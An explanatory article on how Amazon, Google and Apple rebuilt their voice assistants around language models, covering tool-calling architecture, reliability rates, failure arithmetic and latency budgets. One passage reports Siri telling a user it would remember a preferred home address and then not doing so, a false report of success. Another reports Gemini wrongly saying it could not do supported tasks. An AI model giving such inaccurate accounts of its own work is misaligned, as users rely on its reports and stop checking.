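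By February 2025, Amazon was describing Alexa+ as rebuilt from the ground up. Amazon explained that language models don't inherently support APIs, the fixed sets of commands through which one program operates another. Alexa needed APIs to do anything outside the conversation, so Amazon built a new architecture that let models call APIs and string several calls together, for example to book a restaurant table and then text the plan to a friend. For companies without a suitable API, Amazon taught Alexa+ to complete the task on the company's website as a person would. The reviewer found this ability missing from Siri AI.

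Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, described the work in detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine-made transcript. Tran's colleague Sai Rupanagudi had explained that he has a dog called Daisy and a camera pointing towards her food bowl, and that he asked Alexa to let him know if she had not been fed by noon. Tran used this request to show the choices the model has to make:

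1. It chooses an "expert", Amazon's name for a group of related tools. The request could belong to the expert for notifications, reminders or calendars.
2. It chooses one of that expert's APIs, such as the one that creates a reminder.
3. It fills in the details: when to check, under what condition, how often, whom to notify and what the message should be.

Tran thought choosing the expert was probably the most important and difficult step, because it is very hard to recover from a wrong choice. As with the question about the flight, an error at any step can spoil the result.

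At first the team tried to improve the model's accuracy by adding examples to its prompt, the text it receives with each request. Each example paired something a user might say with the correct API call. The engineers added another whenever they found a bug, but accuracy eventually fell because the prompt had become too long, some examples contradicted each other, and the model was following particular cases too closely. The team had to remove many of the examples. Even an obvious instruction, to use the "create reminder" API to create a reminder, did harm by taking up space.

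Tran compared the process to squeezing a balloon, because the engineers kept fixing problems in one area and causing them in another. To turn on the right light, the model needs a list of the lights in the house, but when the user asks for music, the same list is irrelevant and makes the model less accurate. The older Alexa had some protection against this because its skills were isolated from one another, but that separation is much harder to maintain when many functions share a model and a prompt. Tran said redesigning the APIs helped because it made their purpose more obvious, so the model could manage without the examples.

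Tran recalled the team's excitement when the system first worked "more often than not". They had redone an architecture that had served customers for ten years, and still had far more work to do than they had done. He may have had reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since he was speaking at an event run by Amazon's own cloud business, but former employees who spoke to the Financial Times had no such reason and also blamed the difficulty of combining old and new. Tran also said the models his team started with were much less capable than those available by the time of his talk, so a company starting the same job in late 2026 would have an easier time.

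Even after the rebuild, Alexa+ doesn't use a language model for everything. Tran said "Alexa, stop" does not need one, and that a smaller, purpose-built model answers questions about documents a user has emailed to Alexa, such as a child's school timetable. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, said in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that Alexa+ uses more than 70 models. Choosing among them was also a way to save time.

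Some parts of the old Alexa could not be turned into tools for a language model. A team of comedy writers had built a database of jokes and responses, including replies to the many people who proposed marriage. Rausch said that Amazon now has to influence such answers through the models' training. The writers could read every line before a customer heard it, but Amazon has no list of Alexa+'s answers to check in advance.

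Amazon also tried to spare its partners the rebuild. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on Amazon's All Things Distributed blog, says that new tools let developers build services for Alexa without having to interpret natural language themselves. Developers provide an API, and Amazon's models handle the conversation. In Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025), a Spotify director praised Amazon for insulating Spotify from the complexities of the overhaul.

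Because of this insulation, Amazon did more of the work itself and smaller partners had to wait. In January 2025 Thomas Lindgren, whose Swedish company Wanderword makes content for Alexa, said he was still waiting for details of how to create new functions. Outside developers had built tens of thousands of skills for the old Alexa, but in 2026 Amazon was still working directly with "select partners" to bring their services into Alexa+, with its own engineers helping. Amazon has kept more control over these connections than Apple, which depends on thousands of developers to declare what Siri can do, but it can add them only as fast as its staff can help.

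### Google starts again on speakers

Before replacing Google Assistant on speakers, Google tested adding Gemini to it on two speaker models. The old assistant stayed in place, and Gemini supplied some of the answers. The speaker played a chime before each of these so users could tell that it came from the language model. Google ended the experiment as it prepared to launch Gemini for Home.

Gemini for Home, which began rolling out to speakers and displays in October 2025, replaced Google Assistant outright. 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant starts rolling out in Early Access* reported that users could decline the upgrade but could not go back once they had accepted it. Phone users who missed a function could still return to the old assistant at that time, but speaker owners who had upgraded had to wait for Google to fix the new one.

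Kattukaran (2025), the Google executive in charge of its home products, wrote in late October that Gemini for Home supported all the same actions as Google Assistant. But on 6 November he added advice for people whose alarms had gone wrong, such as a user who asked for 5pm and got 5am. He suggested that they send Google feedback and try again with a more specific request. According to Android Authority, Google was responding to concerns that Gemini for Home did not complete requests as well as Assistant.

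These are some of the repairs in Google's release notes for Google Home (Google, 2026) that concern things people could already do with Google Assistant or would have expected to work.

| Function | What Google changed | Date of the note |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the kitchen" | Now affects only the lights, not other devices in the room | 2 March 2026 |
| Repeating alarms, such as every weekday | Fixed | 17 March 2026 |
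| Snoozing an alarm | Fixed | 17 March 2026 |
| Follow-up requests without "Hey Google" | Returned, in more languages than before | 21 April 2026 |
| Morning and afternoon alarms | Stopped mixing up a.m. and p.m. | 5 May 2026 |
| Apple Music | Playback restored after a fault | 27 May 2026 |
| Music and lights | Fewer false claims that Gemini could not do a supported task | 27 May 2026 |

Kattukaran's statement and this list can both be true, because a supported action may still fail. In the older design, an engineer could find a missing intent by looking. But a language model can have an alarm tool that accepts repeating alarms and still not use it properly, or reply that it can't play music when it can. Google could find many of these faults only after people tried the requests at home, which is presumably why it asked users to report the exact words that failed.

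Commands that users had invented themselves also caused difficulty. Someone who has set up an automation called "party time" expects "OK Google, party time" to start it. Older software could match the words to the saved name, but a language model may treat them as a remark and reply. Google reported in March 2026 that such commands would work more reliably, and in late April it was still refining them so that other smart home commands would not interfere.

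Interpreter mode eventually came back in another form. By March 2026 a user could ask a speaker to act as a Spanish interpreter through Gemini Live, and Google offered translation among 30 languages, but only to subscribers to Google Home Premium.

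## How reliable does an assistant have to be?

Many of the functions that Google repaired in Gemini for Home had worked only some of the time. Amazon and Apple found the same kind of fault before release and had to decide how often a feature could fail and still be good enough for customers. Neither has published a threshold, but people inside both companies have described what they were aiming for.

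The most specific figure comes from a staff meeting at Apple in March 2025, a week after the company postponed the personalised Siri. Robby Walker, the senior director then overseeing Siri, told his team that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. He thought the team could raise those percentages "so that users get something they can really count on". *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by The Edge Malaysia, gives the fullest account and relies on people with knowledge of the meeting.

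Walker also showed the features working. Siri found his driver's licence number, picked out specific photos of a child, put content into an email and added the recipients. Not long before, Federighi had found that the licence search was broken on his own phone. Both men could have been using similar software, since a feature that succeeds four times in five will work in most demonstrations.

It is unclear whether Walker's range reflects differences between features, with some succeeding two-thirds of the time and others 80%, or variation from one test to the next. The choice of requests also matters, because engineers who know what Siri can do will probably ask for things it is good at.

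Amazon's targets were stricter but vaguer. Prasad, by then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that "Hallucinations have to be close to zero", and called this an open problem for the whole industry. In the same article, which The Irish Times republished, an Amazon employee said the wider task was to get Alexa to work "close to 100 per cent of the time". Both 99% and 99.9% are close to 100%, but a 99% success rate allows ten times as many failures. Prasad said the services connected to Alexa received billions of requests a week. Even at 99.9%, a million of every billion requests would fail.

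In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch the new Siri runs into snags* (2026) reported on Apple's next round of tests but gave no percentages. It said that Siri did not always process requests properly and could be slow. Testers complained of inaccuracy, and a bug made Siri cut people off when they spoke too quickly. Employees could try early versions of the more advanced in-app actions, such as finding an image, editing it and sending it to a contact in one command, but these did not always work reliably. The feature most likely to be delayed was personal data search, which was meant to let a user ask for a podcast that a friend had shared in an old text message and hear it immediately.

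Siri also sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself. This might not matter much for a general knowledge question, which ChatGPT would probably answer well, but it would defeat the purpose for a question about the user's own messages. A tester who counted only bad answers would therefore record fewer failures than one who counted every misrouted request.

### Failures per week

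A success rate is easier to judge when converted to a number of failures. The table is for someone who makes ten requests a day, assuming each has the same chance of success regardless of how the others turn out.

| Success rate | Failures per week | Average gap between failures | Chance of a day with no failure | Chance of a week with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 23 | 7 hours | 2% | Almost none |
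| 80% | 14 | 12 hours | 11% | Almost none |
| 95% | 3.5 | 2 days | 60% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 10 days | 90% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 0.07 | 100 days | 99% | 93% |

Even at the top of Walker's range, an iPhone owner would have had two failures a day. At 99% reliability, the assistant would fail about once every ten days. People might accept that for flight times, but perhaps not for a morning alarm.

The last two columns use the rule that if the chance of success is *p*, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*. An alarm that works 80% of the time will go off on all five weekdays in about one week in three. At 99%, the chance of getting through 250 working days, roughly a year, without a missed alarm is 8%. At 99.9% it is 78%, so about one person in five would still miss an alarm during the year.

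It takes a lot of testing to tell the higher rates apart. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that the technology writer David Pogue had tried 125 requests on the released Siri AI and been impressed. Even if all 125 had succeeded, the result could not have ruled out a failure rate of around 2%, because an assistant that fails 2.4% of the time has a 5% chance of such a run. Showing 99.9% reliability by the same standard takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. Engineers would also have to repeat much of this testing whenever they changed the model or its prompt, because a fix in one area can cause trouble in another, as Tran found with Alexa+.

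### Requests with several steps

Most of the new features involved several steps, and a request succeeds only if every step does. If each of five steps works 98% of the time, the whole request works about 90% of the time (0.98^5). To reach 99% overall, each step has to work about 99.8% of the time, or fail only once in 500 tries. The question about the mother's flight takes seven steps, including hearing it correctly, so at 98% each Siri would answer it successfully about 87% of the time.

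A five-step request that succeeds 80% of the time could have steps that each succeed about 96% of the time. If the request succeeds two-thirds of the time, each step could still succeed about 92% of the time. If Walker's features were roughly like this, the engineers responsible for any one step would have seen it work nearly every time. That would fit what Apple employees told Bloomberg, that individual features looked good but problems appeared when engineers combined them.

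Multiplying the rates is strictly correct only if 98% is how often a step works when all the earlier steps have gone right. Teams tend to test their parts separately, on tidier input than the finished assistant will receive. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested the effect of spoken wording by rephrasing test questions as people might say them. Across 30 combinations of five models and several tests, casual spoken wording reliably lowered accuracy in 21 and raised it in one. Formal spoken wording did about half as much damage. Adding filler words to clean text hurt most of the models, but removing them from casual speech did not restore accuracy. The five models were openly available ones such as Llama and Mistral, and the strongest models may cope better. Still, a language model that handles 98% of typed requests will probably handle fewer spoken ones.

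In principle, later steps can make up for earlier ones. If a search of the user's email finds nothing, a model can try different words, so the request succeeds more often than the multiplication predicts. This works less well when the assistant has misheard something. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how voice agents built on GPT, Gemini and Grok models took down details from callers. The agents could read a detail back or ask the caller to spell it.

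| Model | Details right at first | Errors put right after a check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 31% | 27% |
| Gemini | 35% | 37% |
| Grok | 58% | 24% |

Even with the caller there to help, GPT and Gemini did only about as well on the second attempt as on the first, and Grok did much worse, although second attempts covered only details that had already proved difficult. Agents often stuck to the error or made up a replacement. The low first-time scores suggest that the test used unusually hard details, so these figures don't show how often Alexa or Siri mishears a request. They do show that adding a confirmation step to a voice assistant may not fix as many errors as its designers hope.

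### Failures that cluster

The same request often fails repeatedly for the same person, although the table above treats each failure as independent. Before the upgrades, Alexa might mishear a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "maj and dragons". It would then always reply that it could not find this, according to *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), an Amazon paper. Some customers gave up, while others pronounced the name more carefully. To fix this, Amazon looked for rewordings that had succeeded and had Alexa substitute them automatically.

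Rebuilt assistants have repeatable faults too. In *Siri AI broken* (2026), on Apple's developer forum, a tester reported that "When is the next Friday the 13th?" produced an error message every time, even after restarting the device. Another tester had had the same problem since the first beta and had found no fix.

How many customers see failures depends on how those failures are clustered, as well as on the average success rate. Suppose an assistant succeeds 99% of the time overall. If every customer has the same 99% chance with each request, about half of them will see a failure in any given week. If instead the assistant always fails for one customer in a hundred and never fails for the rest, only 1% will. Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. For a given average, *p* to the power *k* therefore tends to underestimate how many people get through a week without a failure,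 and it doesn't measure how often the assistant fails for the customers it serves worst.

*τ-Elicitation* offers a little evidence that the caller's voice also matters. Gemini's success seemed to vary among the five caller voices, though the difference was only just statistically significant and no pair of voices stood out. No agent checked details more often with the voice it understood worst.

### The cost of a spoken error

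How often an assistant can fail and still be useful depends on whether the user notices the failures. Suppose that asking Siri when a flight lands takes 10 seconds and looking it up takes a minute. If Siri fails and admits it, the user loses 10 seconds, so asking saves time on average as long as Siri succeeds more than one time in six. If Siri gives a wrong time and the user believes it, they may lose half an hour at the airport, so asking saves time on average only if Siri is right more than 97% of the time.

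By the same reasoning, simple requests have to work even more reliably, because they save so little time. A spoken timer may save 10 seconds over setting one by hand. If a silent failure burns dinner and wastes half an hour, the timer has to work about 99.4% of the time to be worth using. These numbers are made up, but any realistic ones give a similar result.

Errors are harder to notice in speech than in a chatbot's written answer, so people often have to take a voice assistant's reply on trust. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work that found that when an automated aid's reliability drops below about 70 to 75%, people may do worse with it than without it. People often rely on a poor aid anyway, to save their attention for other tasks. These findings concern decision aids and may not carry over exactly to voice assistants, but the bottom of Walker's range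 was below that threshold.

Failures also affect what people are willing to ask for next. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 failures from people who used the older assistants. One user drove to a Taco Bell that the assistant had said was open until 1am and found that it had closed at 11:30pm. The researchers then asked 268 people to imagine their own assistant making some of these mistakes and to rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that it could respond accurately. Confidence averaged about 50 after the assistant misinterpreted a request, but 44 after it understood the request and then did nothing or did the wrong thing. The gap is modest, and people may react differently to a real failure than to an imagined one.

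In interviews, Baughan and colleagues also found that people often stopped using their assistant for the task that had failed, then went back to it after a short time. They regained trust through requests they considered simple, such as playing music. This is a problem for a rebuilt assistant, which may fail at those same requests. Someone whose new assistant mixes up morning and evening alarms has little reason to trust it with a restaurant booking. They had probably stopped checking their alarms years ago, because the old assistant set them correctly.

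False reports of success are worse still, because they give people a reason not to check. A user of the first Siri AI beta described a mild case in *The Siri AI data sources testing and discovery thread*. When asked to "go home", Siri could not consistently tell the user's main residence from a cottage. It said it would remember the preferred address but did not seem to do so reliably, and the user eventually had to correct the setting by hand. If Siri had said it couldn't store the preference, the user could have corrected it straight away.

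### How reliable were the old assistants?

The obvious standard for a new assistant is the one it replaces, but Amazon, Apple and Google do not seem to have published an overall success rate for their older assistants. Amazon's research papers give relative improvements instead. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later version of the rewording system cut what Amazon calls defects by about 26% in English, and by up to 31% across the 11 regional versions of Alexa that used it. A cut of about a quarter could mean that Alexa went from failing 4% of the time to 3%, or from 20% to 15%.

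The best outside measurements come from the investment firm Loup Ventures. In August 2019, it asked each assistant 800 questions on a phone and checked whether the assistant understood them and responded correctly. The questions covered local information, shopping, navigation, general information and commands, such as a reminder to call someone at 2pm. Cult of Mac's *Siri gets smarter, but still can’t keep up with Google Assistant* gives the separate scores for commands.

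| Assistant | Correct, July 2018 | Correct, August 2019 | Commands correct, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| Siri | 79% | 83% | 93% |
| Alexa | 61% | 80% | 69% |

Alexa scored low on commands partly because its phone app could not send text messages or emails or make ordinary phone calls.

The old Siri's 83% in 2019, a little above the 80% at the top of Walker's range, probably understates its everyday reliability. Siri misunderstood only two of the 800 questions but got about 135 wrong, so nearly all its failures must have involved things it did not know or could not do. People learn not to ask for those. According to Baughan and colleagues, most people used voice assistants mainly for basic tasks such as music, timers and shopping lists, where the old assistants probably did much better than 83%. Customers would have compared a new assistant with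 that higher, unmeasured rate. Former employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's team struggled to preserve the old Alexa's consistency while adding free-flowing conversation.

### Did Apple have a higher bar?

Walker gave his staff a flattering explanation for the delay. He said Apple wanted to release the features only when they were polished, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse". Federighi also cited Apple's standards when he explained the delay in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025).

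Apple held the features back more than once, but a high standard explains a delay only if the product would have met a lower one. Software that failed at least one time in five, and perhaps one time in three, would have fallen short of most reasonable standards, especially when the features were meant to work with people's own messages and apps. Walker said some of his staff might be relieved by the delay, which suggests they did not think the decision was close.

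Walker's remark about competitors is hard to check, because none of them published a comparable figure. It does not fit Amazon well, because on the day he spoke Amazon had not yet released Alexa+ to customers, having postponed it over wrong answers in testing. Google is a better example, since it had released Gemini on phones without basic functions such as reminders. But Google's customers could switch back to the old assistant, so a failure mattered less to them. The Amazon employee who wanted Alexa to work nearly 100% of the time said that Amazon, Apple and Google were all releasing their upgrades "slowly and incrementally" because the assistants had to be reliable.

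Apple's own record is mixed. A few months before Walker's meeting, it had released AI summaries of news notifications, then disabled them after users found that they twisted headlines, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Siri’s Growing Pains*. In February 2018, the month Apple's HomePod speaker went on sale, Siri answered 52% of questions correctly on it, according to the *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test* from Deepwater, which also ran the phone tests. Google's speaker had scored 81% and Amazon's 64% in the previous round. Apple had been willing to sell a less accurate assistant than its rivals, at least when the assistant was mainly there to play music and answer questions.

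The standard for the new Siri may also have loosened over time. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg, internal test versions contained a switch to turn on a "preview" of the personal data features, a sign that Apple was considering a release with a warning attached. In September it released Siri AI as a beta. The software had presumably improved a good deal by then, but the beta label also let Apple release it with faults it might not have accepted in a finished product. Apple has published no success rate for Siri AI to compare with Walker's 80%.

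## Where did the seconds go?

An assistant can also give the right answer too late. Chatbot users put up with a delay of several seconds because the screen can show that the model is thinking and then display the text as the model writes it. A voice assistant is usually silent while it works, and people notice silence in speech very quickly.

### How long is too long?

In conversation, people usually start speaking about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). Preparing even one word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so they must begin planning the reply while still listening. Across ten languages, the average wait for an answer to a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign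 language conversations*.

Longer gaps, of 700 milliseconds or more, tend to come before unwelcome answers such as refusals. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question with "Probably not."

People don't expect machines to respond as quickly as people do. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) cites research suggesting that delays under a second feel fluid and longer ones begin to feel disruptive. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, said in the talk he gave with Luu Tran that the old Alexa had to hear, understand and act "within a second or two". Even that is slow for some requests. Tran said customers expect the lights to come on almost instantly, presumably because they compare Alexa with a wall switch.

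### A latency budget

Engineers set a latency budget, which divides the acceptable delay among the steps of a request. Amazon, Apple and Google have not published theirs, but researchers have timed similar systems. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares three agents that negotiate freight prices. A program played the same recorded lines to each agent and timed the wait from the end of each line to the start of the answer. Two of the agents, built with Pipecat and LiveKit, used separate models for recognition, language and speech. The third used OpenAI's GPT-Live, a single model that takes in sound and produces sound.

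The steps below follow the first kind of agent, which is closer to the design described for Alexa:

1. The system decides that the user has finished. This usually took LiveKit 0.58 seconds.
2. Speech recognition produces the final text. This took about 0.23 seconds, but it happened during the first step and so added nothing to the wait.
3. The language model reads its prompt, which contains its instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far, and starts to write. This took about 0.68 seconds.
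4. If the request needs a tool, the model has to run again to read the result. Each response that used a tool took 0.9 to 1.1 seconds longer. The tools did simple things such as checking a price against a limit, so most of the extra second was probably the model's work.
5. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. It normally waits for a complete sentence. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, measured 0.14 seconds for the sentence to be ready and about 0.22 for the first sound.
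6. Sound travels to the agent and back. This took about 0.2 seconds when the agent ran on the same computer as the test program, and 0.6 when it went through a server on the internet.

The next table applies these figures to two requests. The simple one is "turn on the kitchen light". The other is "When does Mom's flight land, and when should I leave to meet her?", which needs an email search, then a flight tracker, then a maps service. The order is fixed because the tracker needs the flight number from the email and the maps service needs the arrival time.

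| Step | Kitchen light (seconds) | Mom's flight (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognition, beyond the step above | 0 | 0 |
| Model reads its prompt and starts to write | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tool calls, each with a further model pass | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Waiting for outside services (illustrative) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| First sentence of the reply is ready | 0.1 | 0.1 |
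| Speech synthesis starts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sound travels both ways | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 6.6 |

The waits for outside services are made up, and the other figures come from different systems, so the totals are only a rough guide. The first total is probably about right, since Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a median of 2.8 to 3.2 seconds for responses that used a tool. The kitchen light would come on about a second before the voice confirmed it, because the model's second pass and the speech come afterwards.

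The measured case closest to the second request is a phone assistant, built by Qualcomm researchers, that can use web search, a calendar and alarms. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that its median wait was 5.8 seconds and that the slowest one per cent of its replies took about 20 seconds.

Medians also hide a lot of variation. In 31% of responses, LiveKit's software predicted that the speaker might not have finished and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. That would increase the delay for the kitchen light from 3 seconds to almost 5.

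Published response times are often shorter than the wait a listener experiences. OpenAI gives GPT-Live's response time as about 0.8 seconds, but Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.4 seconds. Most of the difference was the time sound took to pass through OpenAI's service and back. Qiu and colleagues report 755 milliseconds for their agent, but this is exactly the sum of three steps (the model's first word, the first sentence and the speech) and leaves out the 700 milliseconds of silence the agent waits for before deciding the user has finished.

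### Slow versions of Alexa and Siri

Daniel Rausch of Amazon recalled an early internal demonstration in which Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song. He called the delay "excruciating" and said it made the team rethink its approach, according to The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), a republished New York Times article. He blamed the delay on the long instructions the models had to follow.

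Tran described a similar stage, when the team had reached the accuracy they wanted, "but then everything was so slow". In early November 2024, an internal memo that Del Rey obtained said latency "remains a critical issue requiring significant improvements" before the new Alexa could launch. Some employees feared the product would fail if Amazon released it as it was, and one worried that executives would feel pressured to release it anyway. Testers rated their satisfaction with it at 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5.

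The memo is good evidence that slowness helped delay the launch past 2024. Slowness was probably not the last obstacle, because Amazon's final postponement, in early 2025, followed wrong answers in testing.

Apple had the same trouble a year later. In *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, a February 2026 Bloomberg report, Gurman wrote that internal versions in late 2025 were very sluggish and that people working on them thought Apple would have to delay the release by months. By February, Siri still sometimes took too long and had problems with complex requests that needed more processing. Apple then postponed the release, but the report also describes accuracy problems and doesn't show how much of the delay was due to speed.

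Amazon released Alexa+ before it had fixed the delays. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, who tested it during early access, found that some requests took up to 15 seconds. She waited more than 10 seconds for the weather or a song, according to a passage quoted by the blogger M.G. Siegler. Lights and the thermostat responded fast enough, which she assumed was because Alexa controlled them over a local connection.

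These are one reviewer's timings in one home, but 10 seconds for the weather is far longer than the budget above predicts for a request with one tool. Futurism reported that Pattison Tuohy partly blamed underpowered hardware. Siegler doubted this, and he is probably right, since an Echo sends most of the work to Amazon's servers. Extra model passes or long prompts seem more likely causes. Notebookcheck found a smaller slowdown on older devices, where even simple commands took noticeably longer than before but still only a few seconds. An Italian test from June 2026, Moauro (2026), *Alexa+ alla prova*, still gave speed as the weak point in its headline.

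Google's speakers had similar problems. According to Android Authority, Google said its March 2026 update would make common commands such as "Turn on the lights" up to 40% faster. Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Improves its Responsiveness and Contextual Logic* describes an update that cut up to 1.5 seconds from controlling lights or plugs. Some of those commands must therefore have taken well over 1.5 seconds, long enough that a wall switch could be more convenient. Even so, *Google Home Speaker's response times have gotten so sluggish, users report* (Diaz, 2026) described new complaints in July about Google's latest speaker and several of its other products.

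### Cutting people off

One easy way to save time is to wait for less silence before deciding that the user has finished. By default, Pipecat waits for 0.2 seconds of silence and LiveKit for 0.55 before applying a further check. Popoca Moran and colleagues note that this makes Pipecat faster and LiveKit less likely to cut people off mid-sentence. The extra check that Raju and colleagues tested at Amazon involved the same trade-off.

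Cutting the user off wastes more time than it saves, because the user has to start again. It can also change the request. "Set an alarm for seven" is a complete sentence, but the user may have been about to add "thirty".

A bug in Apple's test versions made Siri cut people off when they spoke too quickly. This is a little odd, because fast speakers tend to leave shorter pauses, so a rule that ends a request after a set silence should cut them off less often than other people. Siri may have been judging the end of a request partly from the sound or wording, and misjudged fast speech, but Gurman does not give a cause.

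An assistant can also misjudge speech while it is talking. Listeners often say "uh-huh" or "ok" to show they are following, without meaning to interrupt. When Popoca Moran and colleagues played such words while their agents were speaking, the Pipecat and LiveKit agents with default settings stopped almost every time and sometimes took the word as an answer. Such an "ok" led the agent to record a deal in three of Pipecat's 15 calls and two of LiveKit's, but in none of GPT-Live's. The numbers are small, but the mistake is serious because the caller had not agreed to anything.

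### How engineers win time back

Some requests don't need a large language model. Using fixed code to switch on the kitchen light removes the two model passes and cuts the latency budget from 3 seconds to about 1.2. Amazon handles "Alexa, stop" in roughly this way. It sends other requests to whichever model suits them, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. In February 2025 Amazon presented this routing as its answer to an "inherent tension" between accuracy and speed.

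The drawback is that the system has to estimate how hard a request is before it has fully interpreted it. "Turn on the kitchen light" is easy, but "turn on the kitchen light if I'm not back by dark" begins with the same words. If the router sends the second request to fixed code, the light comes on at once, regardless of the condition.

Another remedy is to reduce the number of model passes. Tran said this produced the biggest gain for Alexa+, mainly by merging several small commands into one larger one. In the flight example, one tool that found the email, looked up the flight and worked out the drive would save two further passes, or about 2 seconds of the 6.6. But somebody at the company has to foresee that people will want those three things together, which is a small step back towards the older design.

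Much of a prompt, including the instructions and the list of tools, is the same every time. With prompt caching, the service stores the model's calculations for that part and reuses them. This works only up to the point where the new prompt differs from the old one, so engineers put the stable text first and anything that varies, such as the user's request, at the end. Amazon's team also replaced long identifiers with short stand-ins so that differences between customers would not break the match. Caching is now common, but Tran said it was not available when his team began, and that they had to develop it with Amazon's cloud business and the companies that supplied the models.

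The best prompt order for caching may not be the best for accuracy. Models tend to give more weight to what comes late in the prompt, Tran said, so an important rule may work better near the end, where caching helps less.

Systems can also start before they have everything they need. In Qiu and colleagues' streaming design, speech synthesis begins on the first sentence while the model is still writing the second. They estimate that this cuts the wait from about 1.6 seconds to 0.9. Alexa starts looking up the user's account and the device's time zone as soon as it hears its wake word. The experimental agent in *Voice-Light* (2026) could begin preparing a reply before it was sure the user had finished. Its median wait was 667 milliseconds, compared with 1,513 when it did not use this head start, though the second figure comes from only four replies.

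Jung and colleagues applied the idea to tools. Once the user had spoken six words, their software looked for likely web searches and ran them while the user was still talking. The median wait fell from 5.8 seconds to 4.6. In a set of 24 requests in which the speaker corrected or withdrew something or changed the subject, all 21 early searches were wasted. They used some network traffic but did no harm, because the researchers allowed only searches to start early, not changes to alarms or calendars.

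Alexa+ can use two models in a similar way. A small, fast model predicts what the user wants, and Alexa starts acting on that prediction while a larger, more accurate model processes the same request. If the models agree, Alexa has saved time. Otherwise, it discards the first result. Tran warned that this is safe only for actions that are harmless or can be undone, since users don't want the wrong light to come on for half a second. It also means paying to run two models for one request.

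A single model that handles sound directly avoids some of the steps. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compared a speech model with a pipeline of separate recognition and language models on the same type of chip. For nine requests in ten, the speech model produced its first token within about 40 milliseconds and the pipeline within about 800. GPT-Live did not have as large an advantage in the freight tests, partly because of the distance to OpenAI's service. It also passed its tool calls to an ordinary text model, so each call still added about 0.9 seconds. Engineers cannot observe or adjust the stages inside a single speech model, which makes faults harder to trace.

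### Running the model on the phone

Running the model on the device avoids the trip to a server and back, but it takes a lot of memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and the device normally has to hold all of them in working memory, which is fast but scarce. For example, twenty billion parameters stored at four bits each would fill 10 gigabytes, which is most of the working memory in even an expensive phone. Flash storage, where a phone keeps photos and apps, has plenty of room but is much slower.

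Apple's largest on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters, all stored in flash. It activates only 1 to 4 billion of them for any one request, which would need 0.5 to 2 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. It builds on an established design called a mixture of experts, in which a model divides many of its parameters into groups, called "experts", and uses only some of the groups at a time.

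Mixture-of-experts models usually choose new experts for every token. A phone cannot copy experts out of flash that quickly, so Apple's model chooses once for the whole prompt and updates the selection only occasionally as it generates text. A small part of the model selects the experts based on the request, and the phone loads them into memory beside a large group of shared experts that are always active. Apple also sets in advance how many parameters each feature may use. Dictation and Siri's more expressive voices use 1 billion.

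This reduces the loading time but has drawbacks. Experts chosen at the start may suit the end of a long answer less well, which is presumably why the model reselects them. The model runs only on Apple's most capable devices, and no more than a fifth of it is active at once. Apple sends its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks with many tool calls, to a larger model on servers in Google's data centres. Siri AI's orchestrator may therefore still send a request like the flight question over the network, where the seconds are hardest to save.

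Running the model on the device does not guarantee speed either. The Qualcomm assistant ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a high-end Samsung phone, and its median wait was still 4.6 seconds after the improvements.

### Why speed and reliability pull against each other

Most ways to make an assistant more reliable give the model more to do. One of the simplest is to let it reason in writing before it acts, which is called chain of thought. Models write far more slowly than they read. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, a small model took about 34 milliseconds for each token after the first. At that rate, a hundred tokens of reasoning, or roughly 75 words, would add 3.4 seconds before the model began its command. Tran said Alexa's engineers used chain of thought during development because it could improve accuracy and helped them find faults, but that it was too slow to leave on for customers.

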